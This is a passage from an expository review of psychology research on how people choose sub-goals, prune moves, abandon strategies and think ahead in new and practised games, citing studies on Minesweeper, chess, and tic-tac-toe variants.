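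There was a weak link between the sub-goals people named and the routes they had taken. People who more often named sub-goals had taken somewhat shorter routes. When several routes were equally short, participants had taken one through the place they later named as a sub-goal 75.4% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected by chance. The instructions had suggested that setting sub-goals might help, so the study is better evidence about which sub-goals people choose than about whether they would set any without prompting. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* offers some evidence on the second question, from an experiment with only ten people. They made deliveries around a town with a bottleneck, and nobody mentioned sub-goals to them. When asked to mark all the places on the shortest route in any order, they tended to mark the bottleneck first.

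### Reusing earlier solutions

A player who has already found a good route to a sub-goal can remember it instead of planning it again. Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015), in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, studied how people combine such shortcuts. Participants started in one of six places and planned three to five moves, as Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015) describe in a commentary, *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*. Most moves gained or lost a few points, but three moves lost 70 points each and one, from place 1 to place 2, gained 140.

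People tended to divide their plans into fragments that ended with the 140-point move. Huys and colleagues found that this choice of sub-goals reduced the effort of planning by nearly as much as possible. Within each fragment, people searched only part of the tree and often took whatever step looked best locally. They also stored and reused sequences of moves, and which sequences each person came to favour depended on their early experience with the task.

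These savings sometimes led to a slightly worse plan. From place 5, the best five-move route collected the 140 points twice. The other three moves lost 210 points, leaving 70. Participants most often took a different route that earned 60, the second-best result. One likely reason is that the best route began with a large loss, and people tended to prune such branches. Daniel and colleagues note that the popular route was not the quickest way to the 140 points, so impulsively rushing towards them can't explain the choice.

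The 140-point move also made this task unusually easy to divide, because anyone could see that it was worth aiming for. Daniel and colleagues point out that people might not divide a task nearly as well without such an obvious sub-goal, and in many games the player has to discover what is worth aiming for.

### Choosing what to build first

In the networks and the six-place task, a poor sub-goal usually cost a few extra steps or points. In other problems it can make the goal impossible to reach. Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, asked people to build towers on a screen from four types of block. Players could not move a block once they had placed it, so an early mistake might leave a gap that no block would fit. A sub-goal was a rectangular part of the tower to complete next, and its utility was

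U = P − λC

where P is the share of the tower it completes, C is the cost of planning it, and λ sets how much the player minds that cost.

The researchers simulated three planners that use this idea on 500 towers. The first considered only the next sub-goal and reached a dead end on 68.14% of the towers. The second considered the next two and reached a dead end on 17.43%, but it evaluated about 1,141 possible sub-goals on average, compared with 111 for the first. The third compared complete divisions of the tower, up to three sub-goals long. On the towers that all three could finish, the third planner needed the least search to place the blocks, at 8.64 states per tower, against 9.03 for the second and 13.58 for the first. Looking two sub-goals ahead thus gave most of the benefit without comparing every complete plan.

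Binder and colleagues tested whether people can judge how much planning a sub-goal will take. They first measured how long one group took to plan each of many sub-goals. A second group then saw pairs of sub-goals of equal size and picked the one that looked easier to complete quickly. This group picked the easier one 72.63% of the time and took 6.67 seconds on average to choose, less than the 10.27 seconds the first group needed to plan even one of these sub-goals. People can therefore estimate how hard a piece of planning will be without doing all of it. They would need this ability if they choose thoughts by anything like the value of computation.

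The last experiment tested whether people also consider the work that comes after the first sub-goal. Two groups of 100 people chose between first sub-goals that were about equally large and equally hard but left easier or harder work for later, and then had to finish the tower. In both groups, models that included later sub-goals explained the choices better than the model that included only the first, though much of the variation in choices remained unexplained. About a quarter of participants reported that they rarely or never considered how hard the later work would be, and for them the models that included later sub-goals did no better.

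The experiment shows that the difficulty of later steps affects people's choices. But because the two options were so similar in immediate difficulty, it doesn't show how much later difficulty matters when an easy first step is tempting. The researchers also supplied both options, whereas a player in an ordinary game has to think of the sub-goals before comparing them.

### Do people juggle sub-goals?

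Research on memory and attention gives reason to doubt that people can keep many sub-goals in mind at once or switch between them easily. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan put the limit for the focus of attention closer to four. An item can be a familiar group, such as a well-known formation of chess pieces, so a practised player can remember more pieces within the same limit. But the reason for pursuing a sub-goal and whatever the player has worked out so far also take up room in memory. Anderson notes that people have difficulty remembering stacks of sub-goals in the Tower of Hanoi.

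Switching also takes time, even between the rules of a simple sorting task. Going back to a half-finished plan probably takes longer, because the player has to remember the plan as well as the rule.

Sub-goals can reduce the load on memory. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* describes simulated planners that tend to lose their place in a long sequence. Planners that could jump from one sub-goal to the next, without simulating every step between, had fewer decisions to keep track of. They could reach the goal even with severely limited memory, while planners that went through every step could fail completely.

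*Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (Cheyette, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the game Minesweeper to test how memory limits shape what people choose to work on. Each visible number on the board is the count of mines hidden in the squares around it, and the player has to deduce which unknown squares contain mines. A few numbers and the unknown squares next to them form a sub-problem, and solving it provides information for the next one.

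In the first experiment, 103 people (after exclusions) had to solve the squares in a set order. The helpful order kept memory demands low throughout, and the unhelpful one did not. Some participants could see the squares they had already worked through, while others had to remember the answers. People started with lower accuracy in the unhelpful order. The two groups did about equally well at the start, when there was little to remember. As the game went on, those who could see earlier answers stayed as accurate or improved, while those who had to remember them got worse.

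In the second experiment, 55 people chose their own order. They saw the numbers only through a window of 3 by 3 squares that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. Participants marked 92% of squares correctly and took 141 seconds per board on average.

Cheyette and colleagues compared this behaviour with a model that solves the board one sub-problem at a time. The model keeps a list of the arrangements of mines that are still possible. If the list needs more memory than the model has, it forgets some of them at random. At each step it can add another number to the sub-problem or clear its memory and start elsewhere. Adding a number has the value

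Q = E[ information gained − a × information forgotten − b × time taken ]

where a and b set how much forgetting and time matter. Starting elsewhere has a value of zero, so the model tends to leave a sub-problem when it expects to forget more than the extra information is worth.

The memory limit that best fitted people's play was 13.8 bits. By the model's way of counting, a "1" next to four unknown squares takes about 10.8 bits, because the player has to remember which 4 of 16 arrangements of mines are possible. A "1" next to five unknown squares takes about 17.6 bits, which is over the limit, so the model typically drops one or two of the five possibilities. If it drops the one with a mine in the last square, the model may treat that square as safe. The 13.8-bit figure depends on this way of counting and is not a direct measurement of anyone's memory.

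The model closely matched how many squares people had marked correctly and how many errors they had made at each point in the game. It was less accurate about individual squares, with correlations of 0.75 for when people first solved a square, 0.54 for how long they spent on it, and 0.49 for when they made an error on it. Removing the memory limit made the model's predictions on new data far worse. Keeping the limit but ignoring the risk of forgetting worsened them by about a third as much. This suggests that people have some sense of what they are about to forget and choose their next sub-problem accordingly. In a maze task, people likewise decided whether to return to an earlier alternative based on how good they thought their memory was, according to MIT's *How the brain solves complicated problems*.

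The moving window probably made memory matter more than it does on an ordinary board, where every number stays in view. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that people know exactly how much they have forgotten. But in the first experiment, which had no moving window, accuracy still depended on the order of the squares and on whether earlier answers stayed visible.

People mostly hold a few sub-goals at a time, work on one, and rely on the board or on notes for much of the rest, so "juggle" is a poor description of what they do. Their skill is mainly in choosing the order. They often start where the problem is manageable, and many of them avoid first steps that make the later ones harder. When comparing people with machines, it is therefore better to test whether a system chooses the right sub-goal to work on next than how many it can store, since a computer can keep a far longer list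 than any person.

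## How people rule out moves and abandon strategies

A player who works on one sub-goal at a time leaves many possibilities unexamined and has to decide which to drop for good. A player can prove that a move can't be the best one, drop it without proof because it looks bad, or give up a whole approach after seeing evidence against it, as the player with the supposed teleporting pipe did. Proof never discards the only best move, but it requires information that players often lack. Judging a move by how it looks is quicker, but people make fairly predictable mistakes when they do it.

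### Proving that a move cannot be best

Game-playing programs have long used alpha-beta search to rule out moves by proof. It works in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a player has examined every reply to move A and knows that A guarantees a score of 3. The player then turns to move B and finds a reply that would leave a score of only 2. The opponent could choose that reply, so B guarantees at most 2 and is worse than A. The player can drop B without examining the other replies, because they could lower B's guaranteed score but not raise it.

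Alpha is the result the player can already guarantee, here 3. Beta is the lowest result the opponent can already hold the player to. In a deeper search, the program drops a branch as soon as these two numbers show that one side would avoid it.

How much work this kind of proof saves depends on the order of the search, so a program still needs a good guess about where to look first. With 30 moves and 30 replies to each, there are 900 two-ply sequences. A program that starts with the best move, and then tries the strongest reply to each of the others first, examines only 30 + 29 = 59 of them. One that goes through the moves from worst to best rules out nothing and examines all 900.

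Strong chess players seem to be good at guessing which pieces matter. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment in which experts and intermediate players looked for White's best move while a device tracked their eyes. The experts looked more at the pieces that mattered for that move, and the difference appeared within the first five places their eyes came to rest.

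A person planning alone has no opponent to limit what a path can gain, so proving that a path is worse than another requires some other limit, such as the largest gain possible in one step. Suppose a path starts with a loss of 100, one step remains, and no step in the game gains more than 140. The path can't be worth more than 40, so a player who already knows a path worth 50 can rule it out. A player whose best known path is worth 0 has to look further to be sure.

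### Stopping at a large loss

People often don't look past a large loss. Suppose one path loses 100 and then gains 140, for a total of 40, while another loses 20 and then gains 20, for a total of 0. A player who stops considering the first path at the loss of 100 never counts the gain of 140, so they take the second path and end up with 0 instead of 40.

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people plan like this. They used an earlier version of the six-place game that was later used to study how people reuse solutions. The 46 participants first learned where each of two keys led from each place and had to pass a test on it. They then planned sequences of two to eight moves for money. As in the later version, one move gained 140 (here in pence) and three lost a large amount. The rest gained or lost 20.

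The large loss was 140 for 15 people, 100 for 16 and 70 for 15. When it was 140, there was always an equally good sequence that avoided it, so people could ignore every sequence that included the loss and still get the best total. With the smaller losses, the best sequence sometimes included one. For example, the best three-move sequence from place 3 without a large loss ended at −20. Another sequence began with the large loss, then lost 20 and gained 140, for a total of −20 when the large loss was 140, +20 when it was 100 and +50 when it was 70. If people adjust their pruning to how much it lowers their total, they should therefore prune least when the loss is 70.

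To estimate how much people pruned, Huys and colleagues compared several models of their choices. In the pruning model, the value of a move is

Q = r + (1 − γ) × Q′

where r is the immediate gain or loss, Q′ is the value of the best move after it, and γ is the probability that the player stops thinking at that point. This probability takes one value after a large loss, γ_S, and another after any other result, γ_G. If γ_S is 0.6 and γ_G is 0.2, the path with the 100-point loss seems to be worth −100 + 0.4 × 140 = −44, and the other path −20 + 0.8 × 20 = −4. The player will usually choose the worse path.

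A model in which people examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices. The best model, which included pruning (abandoning a sequence partway through), predicted 91%. By this model's estimates, 40 of the 46 participants were more likely to stop examining a sequence after a large loss than after other results. Huys and colleagues found no difference in this tendency between the three groups. People kept pruning even when it cost them money, and it cost them the most where the large loss was 70.

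Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, found the same tendency in 61 more people. The probability that healthy participants stopped planning further ahead when they came to a large loss was about 0.6, slightly higher than in 2012.

People could look past a loss when the problem was small. In the 70-point group, they often took the profitable three-move sequence from place 3, but they tended to avoid the same three moves at the end of a five-move problem.

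The simpler explanation, that people look past the loss but mind losing more than they enjoy winning, does not fully account for their choices. The 100-point loss would have to feel like a loss of 240 points for its path to seem as bad as it would if the player ignored the gain. Huys and colleagues found that people gave losses only about 1.4 times as much weight as gains, and that a model with these weights still needed pruning to explain the choices well. In the later experiment, people pruned even though the large gain counted about three times as much as the large loss.

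The best model from 2012 also included a second bias, toward place 1, which was attractive because the 140-pence gain came on the move after it. When participants at place 6 had only one move left, going to place 1 lost them 20 pence with no chance to collect the 140, while the other move gained them 20. They still went to place 1 about 40% of the time.

### Is this kind of pruning a mistake?

Huys and colleagues call the pruning Pavlovian, meaning that the loss triggers it automatically, whatever the consequences. They compare it to pigeons that keep pecking at a light that signals food, even when every peck cancels the food.

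People who lose money should not necessarily have thought longer, because thinking also takes effort. Suppose a player can choose a safe path worth 0 or a path that starts with a large loss. The next step on the second path gains 140 one time in four and no more than 20 otherwise. If the loss is 140, checking that step can't reveal anything better than the safe path. Checking adds ¼ × 40 = 10 on average if the loss is 100, and ¼ × 70 = 17.5 if it is 70. If the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 12, the player should check only when the loss is 70.

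Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, built a simulated planner on this principle. It works like the player who searches to a certain depth and relies on habit beyond that. The planner has no special reaction to losses, but it still pruned branches behind large losses, more often when the loss was larger or when it could examine fewer branches. Like the human participants, it was less likely to find the best sequence when that sequence contained a large loss, especially in longer problems.

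The simulation differed from people on the easiest problems. Two moves allow only four sequences, and the simulated planner usually found the best one. People often missed it if it contained a large loss. Sezener and colleagues suggest that people stop before they have done all the thinking they could. But checking four sequences takes so little effort that an automatic reaction to losses seems a more natural explanation here. For longer problems, the two accounts predict similar choices, and separating them would require an experiment that records which branches people consider, as the spider's web experiment did.

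If pruning is a reflex, some people resist it better than others. Lavalley, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, gave the version with the 70-point loss to 49 healthy people and 40 with the disorder. Those who pruned more won fewer points. Participants who did better on a separate test, made up of questions with a tempting wrong answer, pruned less. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people who habitually think things through are more likely to keep planning past a loss.

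### Going back on an earlier decision

Pruning happens before the player has tried anything. Noticing partway through that an earlier decision was probably wrong is a different skill. In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (2025), Ramadan, Tang and colleagues from Mehrdad Jazayeri's group at MIT studied this skill using an H-shaped maze.

A ball enters the middle of the crossbar and becomes invisible. It rolls left or right, then turns up or down and stops at one of four exits. The participant hears a click when the ball enters the crossbar, another when it turns, and a third when it stops. The arms differ in length and the ball's speed is constant, so the times between clicks are clues to its path.

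Suppose the ball needs 0.5 seconds to cross the left half of the crossbar and 0.75 seconds to cross the right half. The first interval sounds like 0.58 seconds, so left seems more likely. The second sounds like 0.87 seconds. Both exits on the left are 0.625 seconds away, a poor match, but one exit on the right is 0.875 seconds away. Someone who reconsiders the first decision will choose that exit.

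Ramadan and colleagues compared four models of what people do:

- The optimal model weighs both intervals together for all four exits.
- The hierarchical model chooses a side after the first interval, then an exit on that side, and never goes back.
- The postdictive model waits for the second interval before it chooses a side, but judges each side by its two exits combined.
- The counterfactual model starts like the hierarchical one. If neither exit on the chosen side fits the second interval well enough, it goes back and considers the other side.

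The researchers used a separate task to measure how accurately each person judged short intervals, so they didn't have to adjust that number to make a model fit. Across 47 participants, the counterfactual model predicted the answers best. It had an extra adjustable number for memory errors, but it also did best on data the researchers hadn't used to fit it. In a laboratory version with four people, participants usually looked to one side early on, and they were more likely to switch sides later if they had first looked the wrong way.

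In a further experiment, 42 participants had to follow four invisible balls at once. They did much worse than their sense of timing alone would allow, which explains why people commit to one side. Going back is also difficult, because the player has to remember the first interval. In another experiment, 43 people judged intervals less accurately when they heard the clicks before they saw the maze, and so had to compare the arms with their memory of the clicks.

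The same 43 people then saw only half of the H while they heard the clicks. They could answer straight away or ask to see the other half. People with more reliable memories asked to see it more often, but only when the right exit was in the hidden half, so they weren't simply more curious. MIT's account refers to how good people thought their memory was, but the experiment measured their actual memory, which accounted for only about 18% of the variation between people in how often they looked.

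Ramadan and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the maze. Networks that could consider every exit at once behaved like the optimal model. Those that had to attend to one side at a time, could reconsider, and had an unreliable memory behaved most like people. As the researchers made memory less reliable, the networks reconsidered less often, until they behaved like the hierarchical model. Hierarchical and counterfactual reasoning may therefore be one procedure in which people reconsider more or less often, rather than two strategies they switch between. In the maze, people gave up a decision about left or right, but they didn't have to find a new way of solving the problem.

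Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear whether a plan failed because the idea was wrong or because the player carried it out badly. According to Sarafyazd and Jazayeri's *Hierarchical reasoning by neural circuits in the frontal cortex*, people resolve this by considering how confident they were in their execution over one or more attempts. Someone who is sure they carried out a step correctly has good reason to blame the plan.

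### When a familiar solution hides a better one

People also hold on to approaches for too long. The best-known evidence is the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it with water jars. In one problem of this type, the task is to measure out 100 units using jars that hold 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, participants get one with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The old method gives 42, but filling the 28-unit jar and pouring off 3 works. Many of Luchins's participants declared such a problem impossible, while people who had not done the earlier problems solved it easily.

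Expertise can have the same effect as those practice problems. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) summarises experiments in which Merim Bilalić and colleagues gave strong chess players positions with both a familiar winning idea and a better, less familiar one. Many players missed the better idea. They did only as well as players three standard deviations weaker who saw a version without the familiar idea. In another experiment, experts who were asked to find the fastest checkmate found a familiar five-move mate but missed a three-move one. They said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

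This last result matters because the players had not decided to stop at a good enough move, as someone might do to save effort. They thought they were searching widely, but their first idea was still directing their attention.

Sheridan and Reingold tested when the effect disappears, with 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one position, a familiar-looking attack was good but not best, and eight players in each group chose it. In three other positions, the familiar-looking attack was a blunder. No expert played it, and most club players avoided it. Only one position had a good familiar move, so the exact proportions mean little, but the contrast between good moves and blunders is large. Players tend to reject a familiar idea that fails, though even experts can miss a better one when the familiar idea works reasonably well.

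Perseveration is a more severe failure, in which a person keeps using a rule after feedback shows it no longer works. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, someone who still matches cards by the old rule after several corrections is perseverating. Healthy adults do this much less than people with frontal lobe damage. Diamond's three-year-olds also perseverated. Huys and colleagues cite evidence that monkeys became worse at switching when researchers reduced serotonin in part of the frontal cortex, apparently because the animals were less able to hold back the old response.

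Persisting a little after a failure can be sensible in a game where a good plan sometimes fails through bad luck or poor execution, because a player who changed plans after every failure would abandon good ones. In the card test, however, feedback is always correct, so one "wrong" after ten correct matches is strong evidence that the rule has changed.

### How flexible people are at ruling things out

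In the six-place game, people give up too early on a path that starts badly, while in the chess positions they stay too long with an idea that starts well. In both cases, they judge the option by what they see first. This shortcut saves a lot of thinking and is often right, since most paths that begin with a disaster are bad and most familiar solutions work.

People are most flexible when something visibly goes wrong and they remember enough to trace the cause. This was the case in the maze, the chess blunders and many of the failed attempts in the ARC-AGI-3 games, from which players usually recovered. People are much less flexible when nothing goes wrong. A player who avoids a large loss never sees the gain that would have followed it, and a player who wins in five moves gets no signal that three would have been enough.

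The first premise of the argument against current AI, that people rule out strategies flexibly, is therefore true only with qualifications. A machine could match people at this and still rule out some strategies it should have kept. People, like AI models, sometimes persist with a wrong theory of a game, so a fair comparison has to measure how much contrary evidence each needs before abandoning it.

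## How people think ahead in new games and in practised ones

A player who rules out moves by how they look needs some idea of what a good move looks like. Chess players get this from years of practice. Someone playing a game for the first time has only the rules and whatever carries over from similar games, so looking several moves ahead may not help them much.

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how beginners think, using 121 two-player board games and more than 1,000 people. All the games were variations on tic-tac-toe, in which players take turns placing pieces on a grid and try to get a certain number in a row. Some changed only the board or the length of the line, such as five in a row on a 10 by 10 board. Others changed the rules, so that diagonals did not count, one player placed two pieces on the first turn,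 or completing a line lost the game. Separate groups of people judged games they had never played, played them once against another beginner, or predicted what other beginners would do.

### Judging a game before playing it

In the first task, 238 people read the rules of several games. For each game they estimated how likely a draw was, and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. They had to consider each game for at least a minute and could try out moves on an empty board. The researchers combined the two answers into an expected payoff for the first player, counting a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Someone who gives a draw a 20% chance, and gives the first player 75% of the remaining games, expects

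0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4

Collins and colleagues explain these judgements with a computer model, the Intuitive Gamer, which simulates a few quick games and counts the results. To choose a move within a simulated game, it gives every open square a score:

V = 2^a + 2^b + 2^(1 − d)

Here a is the length of the longest unbroken line the move would give the player, as long as that line could still grow into a winning one; b is the length of the line the opponent would get by moving there, minus a half; and d is the move's distance from the centre of the board, on a scale from 0 to 1. A winning move adds an extra 1 to a. The deduction from b reflects people's tendency to care more about attack than defence, and it does not apply to a move that stops the opponent from winning immediately.

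Suppose a game requires five in a row, and two squares are equally far from the centre. The first would give the player a line of three and deny the opponent a line of two. Leaving out the centre term, it scores 2^3 + 2^1.5 = 10.8. The second would give the player a line of two and deny the opponent a line of three, so it scores 2^2 + 2^2.5 = 9.7. The model picks at random, with probabilities proportional to e^V, where V is the score, so it chooses the first square about 3.2 times as often as the second. Completing a line of five contributes 2^6 = 64 and blocking one contributes 2^5 = 32, so the model almost always takes a win, and almost always blocks one if it can't win.

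The model evaluates only the position right after its own move. Because *a* counts only the longest line, a move that creates two threats at once gets no more credit for attack than a move that creates one. A player who looked further ahead would see that the opponent may be able to block only one of the two threats.

The model evaluates a whole game by playing both sides from the empty board to the end several times. If the first player wins four of six simulated games, loses one and draws one, the expected payoff is (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5.

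The table compares this model with others that choose moves differently. R² is the share of the variation between games in people's average judgements that a model explains. The Expert Gamer searches several moves ahead and scores the whole board, as in earlier research on practised players. Monte Carlo tree search, which is common in strong game-playing programs, plays these games almost perfectly.

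| How the simulated players choose moves | R² |
|---|---:|
| Intuitive Gamer | 0.81 |
| Expert Gamer, searching about five moves ahead | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.60 |
| Intuitive Gamer without randomness | 0.53 |
| Random moves | 0.47 |

The Intuitive Gamer predicted participants' answers about as well as any model could, given that half of the participants' answers predicted the other half's with an R² of about 0.82. It was also about 700 times as fast as the Expert Gamer and evaluated about 0.2% as many positions.

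Such shallow thinking still gives reasonable answers. Collins and colleagues could find or estimate the result of perfect play for 78 of the games, and people's judgements matched those results with an R² of 0.62. However, the instructions told people to assume that both players would play reasonably, so even someone capable of looking far ahead might have pictured two ordinary players. These judgements are therefore weak evidence about how far ahead people can think.

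Collins and colleagues estimated how many games people simulate from how much their answers disagreed. If each person simulated one game, their answers could only be −1, 0 or 1, and would differ widely. If each simulated hundreds, everyone would give nearly the same answer. Between five and seven simulations best reproduced the actual spread, and the researchers settled on six. But people may disagree partly because they use the answer sliders differently, which would make the estimate too low. The researchers also removed the most unusual tenth of the answers for each game, which would make it too high. When they allowed simulations to stop before the end of the game, the best number was closer to four. Given these uncertainties, it is safer to say that people simulate a handful of games than to say they simulate six.

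*People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (Zhang, Collins and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used 20 partly simulated games and also predicted people's average judgements well. It gives more direct evidence that people simulate games at all. Many participants played against an imaginary opponent on the empty board without being told to, and they often played badly.

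Quick simulations may also help people decide whether a game is worth their time. Another 246 people rated how much fun the games would be, and the highest rating went to a game on a 5 by 5 board in which three in a row loses. Three measures from the Intuitive Gamer's simulations predicted the ratings with an R² of 0.57, against a ceiling of 0.60: how balanced and decisive the game was, how often the model beat a player who moved at random, and how long the game lasted.

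### Playing for the first time

To see what beginners do, Collins and colleagues had 302 people play each other at tic-tac-toe and 40 of the new games. Nobody played the same game twice. Players had no time limit on moves and earned a 50-cent bonus for each win, so they had some reason to think.

The Intuitive Gamer predicted the players' 9,892 moves better than the Expert Gamer or random choice. On average (geometric mean), it gave the move a player made about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice the probability that random choice did. When each player's moves were modelled as a mixture of the three, the Intuitive Gamer made up more than half of the mixture for 243 of the 302 players.

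The Intuitive Gamer did less well on tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and on some of the games where completing a line loses. Towards the end of games, models that looked further ahead did about as well. With fewer open squares, looking ahead takes less effort, and some players may try harder as the result gets closer. People would behave this way if they thought further ahead when the value of computation was higher, but the researchers did this analysis only after seeing the data.

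In the third task, 314 people watched recordings of these games. At three points in each game, they spread five clicks over the squares where they thought the player should move next. Collins and colleagues compared these clicks with each model's probabilities by measuring how much probability would have to move between squares to make the two match. The Intuitive Gamer's probabilities were closest to people's clicks. The Expert Gamer's were further from them than random choice, partly because it favoured a few strong moves that beginners find counterintuitive. It also spread its choices widely in positions where it calculated that a perfect opponent would win whatever the player did, whereas people often still had a clear preference.

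Beginners also had to decide when to stop playing. They accepted 83 of the 142 draws they were offered. Their decisions depended on how likely they were to win and how much longer the game might take, and they were somewhat more willing to play on in games that people expected to be fun.

These results cover only one kind of novelty. The rules were new, but anyone who knows tic-tac-toe already knows that lines matter and that the centre is useful. The researchers chose the model's heuristics for such games, and chess and Go would need different ones. The model does not explain how people invent or revise heuristics. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a player could not measure progress towards the goal until they had guessed what the goal was.

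### What practice changes

One of the 121 games was four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues had already studied what happens when people play this game many times (*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, 2023).

Their model scores a position by counting patterns on the board, such as partly completed lines, and multiplying each count by a weight. It then refines this score with best-first search. Suppose Black has two promising moves, with initial scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model examines the higher-scoring move first and finds three replies for White, which would leave Black with positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the reply that leaves 0.3, so Black's first move is now worth only 0.3. The other move now looks better at 1.8, so the model examines it next.

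To play more like a person, the model prunes moves with low scores and adds random errors to its scores. Before each move, it leaves out some of the patterns at random to represent lapses of attention. The researchers adjusted the weights, the amount of search, the pruning and the error rates to fit each player's moves.

In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it, compared with 5% for a random guess among 20 open squares. In a separate test, 30 people who knew the game watched short sequences of moves and judged whether people or the model had played them. They were right 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Van Opheusden and colleagues also compared 22 alternative models and found that the model needed the patterns, the tree search and the lapses of attention to predict people's choices.

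In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on results, rose by about 90 points, which gives an expected score of about 63% against their earlier selves. By the model's estimates, planning depth increased by about one ply, and the chance of overlooking any particular pattern fell by about five percentage points. Deeper planning accounted for 36 of the 90 points and better attention for 46. The weights people gave to the patterns became slightly less accurate. Players also moved faster in later sessions, so longer thinking time does not explain the deeper planning.

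The results were similar for 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. They planned further ahead and overlooked less as they gained experience. Unlike the laboratory participants, they also became better at judging which patterns mattered, probably because they started out worse at it.

Van Opheusden and colleagues also ran the experiment in which people searched deeper with more time per move but played no better. The 30 participants played under three time limits, the longest of which was 20 seconds per move. By the model's estimates, they overlooked more patterns under that limit, which cancelled out the benefit of searching deeper.

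The researchers inferred these search trees from people's moves, using a model that could be wrong about how people plan. The model has some independent support, because its search also predicted how long people took over a move (average correlation 0.35) and which squares they looked at (correlation 0.54, among ten people whose eyes the researchers tracked). Depth increased with practice under several versions of the model, but the depth itself is less certain. The model's best estimates were four to six plies, more than players reported or earlier studies had found, partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. With a rule that ends the search sooner, the estimates are lower.

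This uncertainty matters when comparing the two studies. At face value, a beginner looks one move ahead, while someone in their first session of four-in-a-row looks about five ahead. A few games of practice are unlikely to make that much difference, so part of the gap probably comes from the models. The Intuitive Gamer gets some of the benefit of lookahead from its scores, because its score for blocking a line takes account of what the opponent could do next. The Expert Gamer considers every legal move at each step, and Collins and colleagues describe no lapses of attention in it. A beginner who looked three moves ahead but overlooked some of the pieces might therefore seem to be playing like the Intuitive Gamer. There is good evidence that beginners use little search, but "one move" describes the best model tested and is not a measurement of anyone's thinking.

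In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) followed 32 beginners over a shorter period, each for at least 11 games. In a small version of Othello, it is tempting to flip as many discs as possible, but this can leave the player with few good moves later. In another game, players had to trap a cat by placing walls, and it was tempting to block the square nearest to it. People typically began to avoid such moves within their first ten games. By the end, all nine people who played the cat game were better at cutting off distant escape routes, and 10 of the 11 Othello players more often found the best move in positions where the choice mattered most. The groups were small, and the study can't separate the effects of looking further ahead from those of judging positions better.

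### Search or recognition in chess

Psychologists have argued about these two explanations for decades, mostly using chess. In a study published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. According to *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*, grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, found better moves faster than candidate masters did, but both groups mentioned a similar number of moves. But in a memory test, stronger players could put more pieces back in the right places after seeing a position than weaker players could.

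In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory test with scrambled positions. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* reports that experts no longer had a large advantage on these positions. Chase and Simon concluded that experts have no larger short-term memory than weaker players, but remember familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, as single items. If chess skill is mainly the ability to recognise such chunks, an expert can find a good move without searching further ahead than a weaker player.

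Play under time pressure seemed to support this view. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster played only slightly below their usual strength when facing about six other grandmasters at once, with little time to look ahead in any one game. But grandmasters also blunder less often in slow games than in rapid ones, so the extra thinking seems to help. A review by Kuperwajs and colleagues describes experiments in which time pressure, or having to count backwards while choosing a move, affected experts more than novices, which suggests that experts benefit more from looking ahead.

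De Groot's comparison may also have hidden a difference in how much players search, because candidate masters, as *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* points out, are already about 600 Elo points stronger than average players. Later studies that included weaker players consistently found that stronger players searched more, although some found that grandmasters searched much less than masters. Campitelli and Gobet suspected that the difficulty of the positions explained the disagreement. In 2004, they tested players on very complex positions and found that skill strongly affected how deeply the players searched and how many positions they considered. Some of the figures were ten times those of earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when a position is complex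 and they have time. If so, judging how much to think is part of chess skill, as the timing data from online chess also suggest.

Pattern recognition can support search. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) defended the theory of chunks against the psychologist Dennis Holding, who had emphasised search. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* proposes one way the two could work together, in which experts' larger chunks have slots for details that vary, so players can quickly store what they find while searching.

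Similarly, van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger four-in-a-row players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to score a position. The researchers suggest that players who recognise these patterns quickly can evaluate more positions in the same time and look further ahead. This would explain how people came to plan deeper while playing faster.

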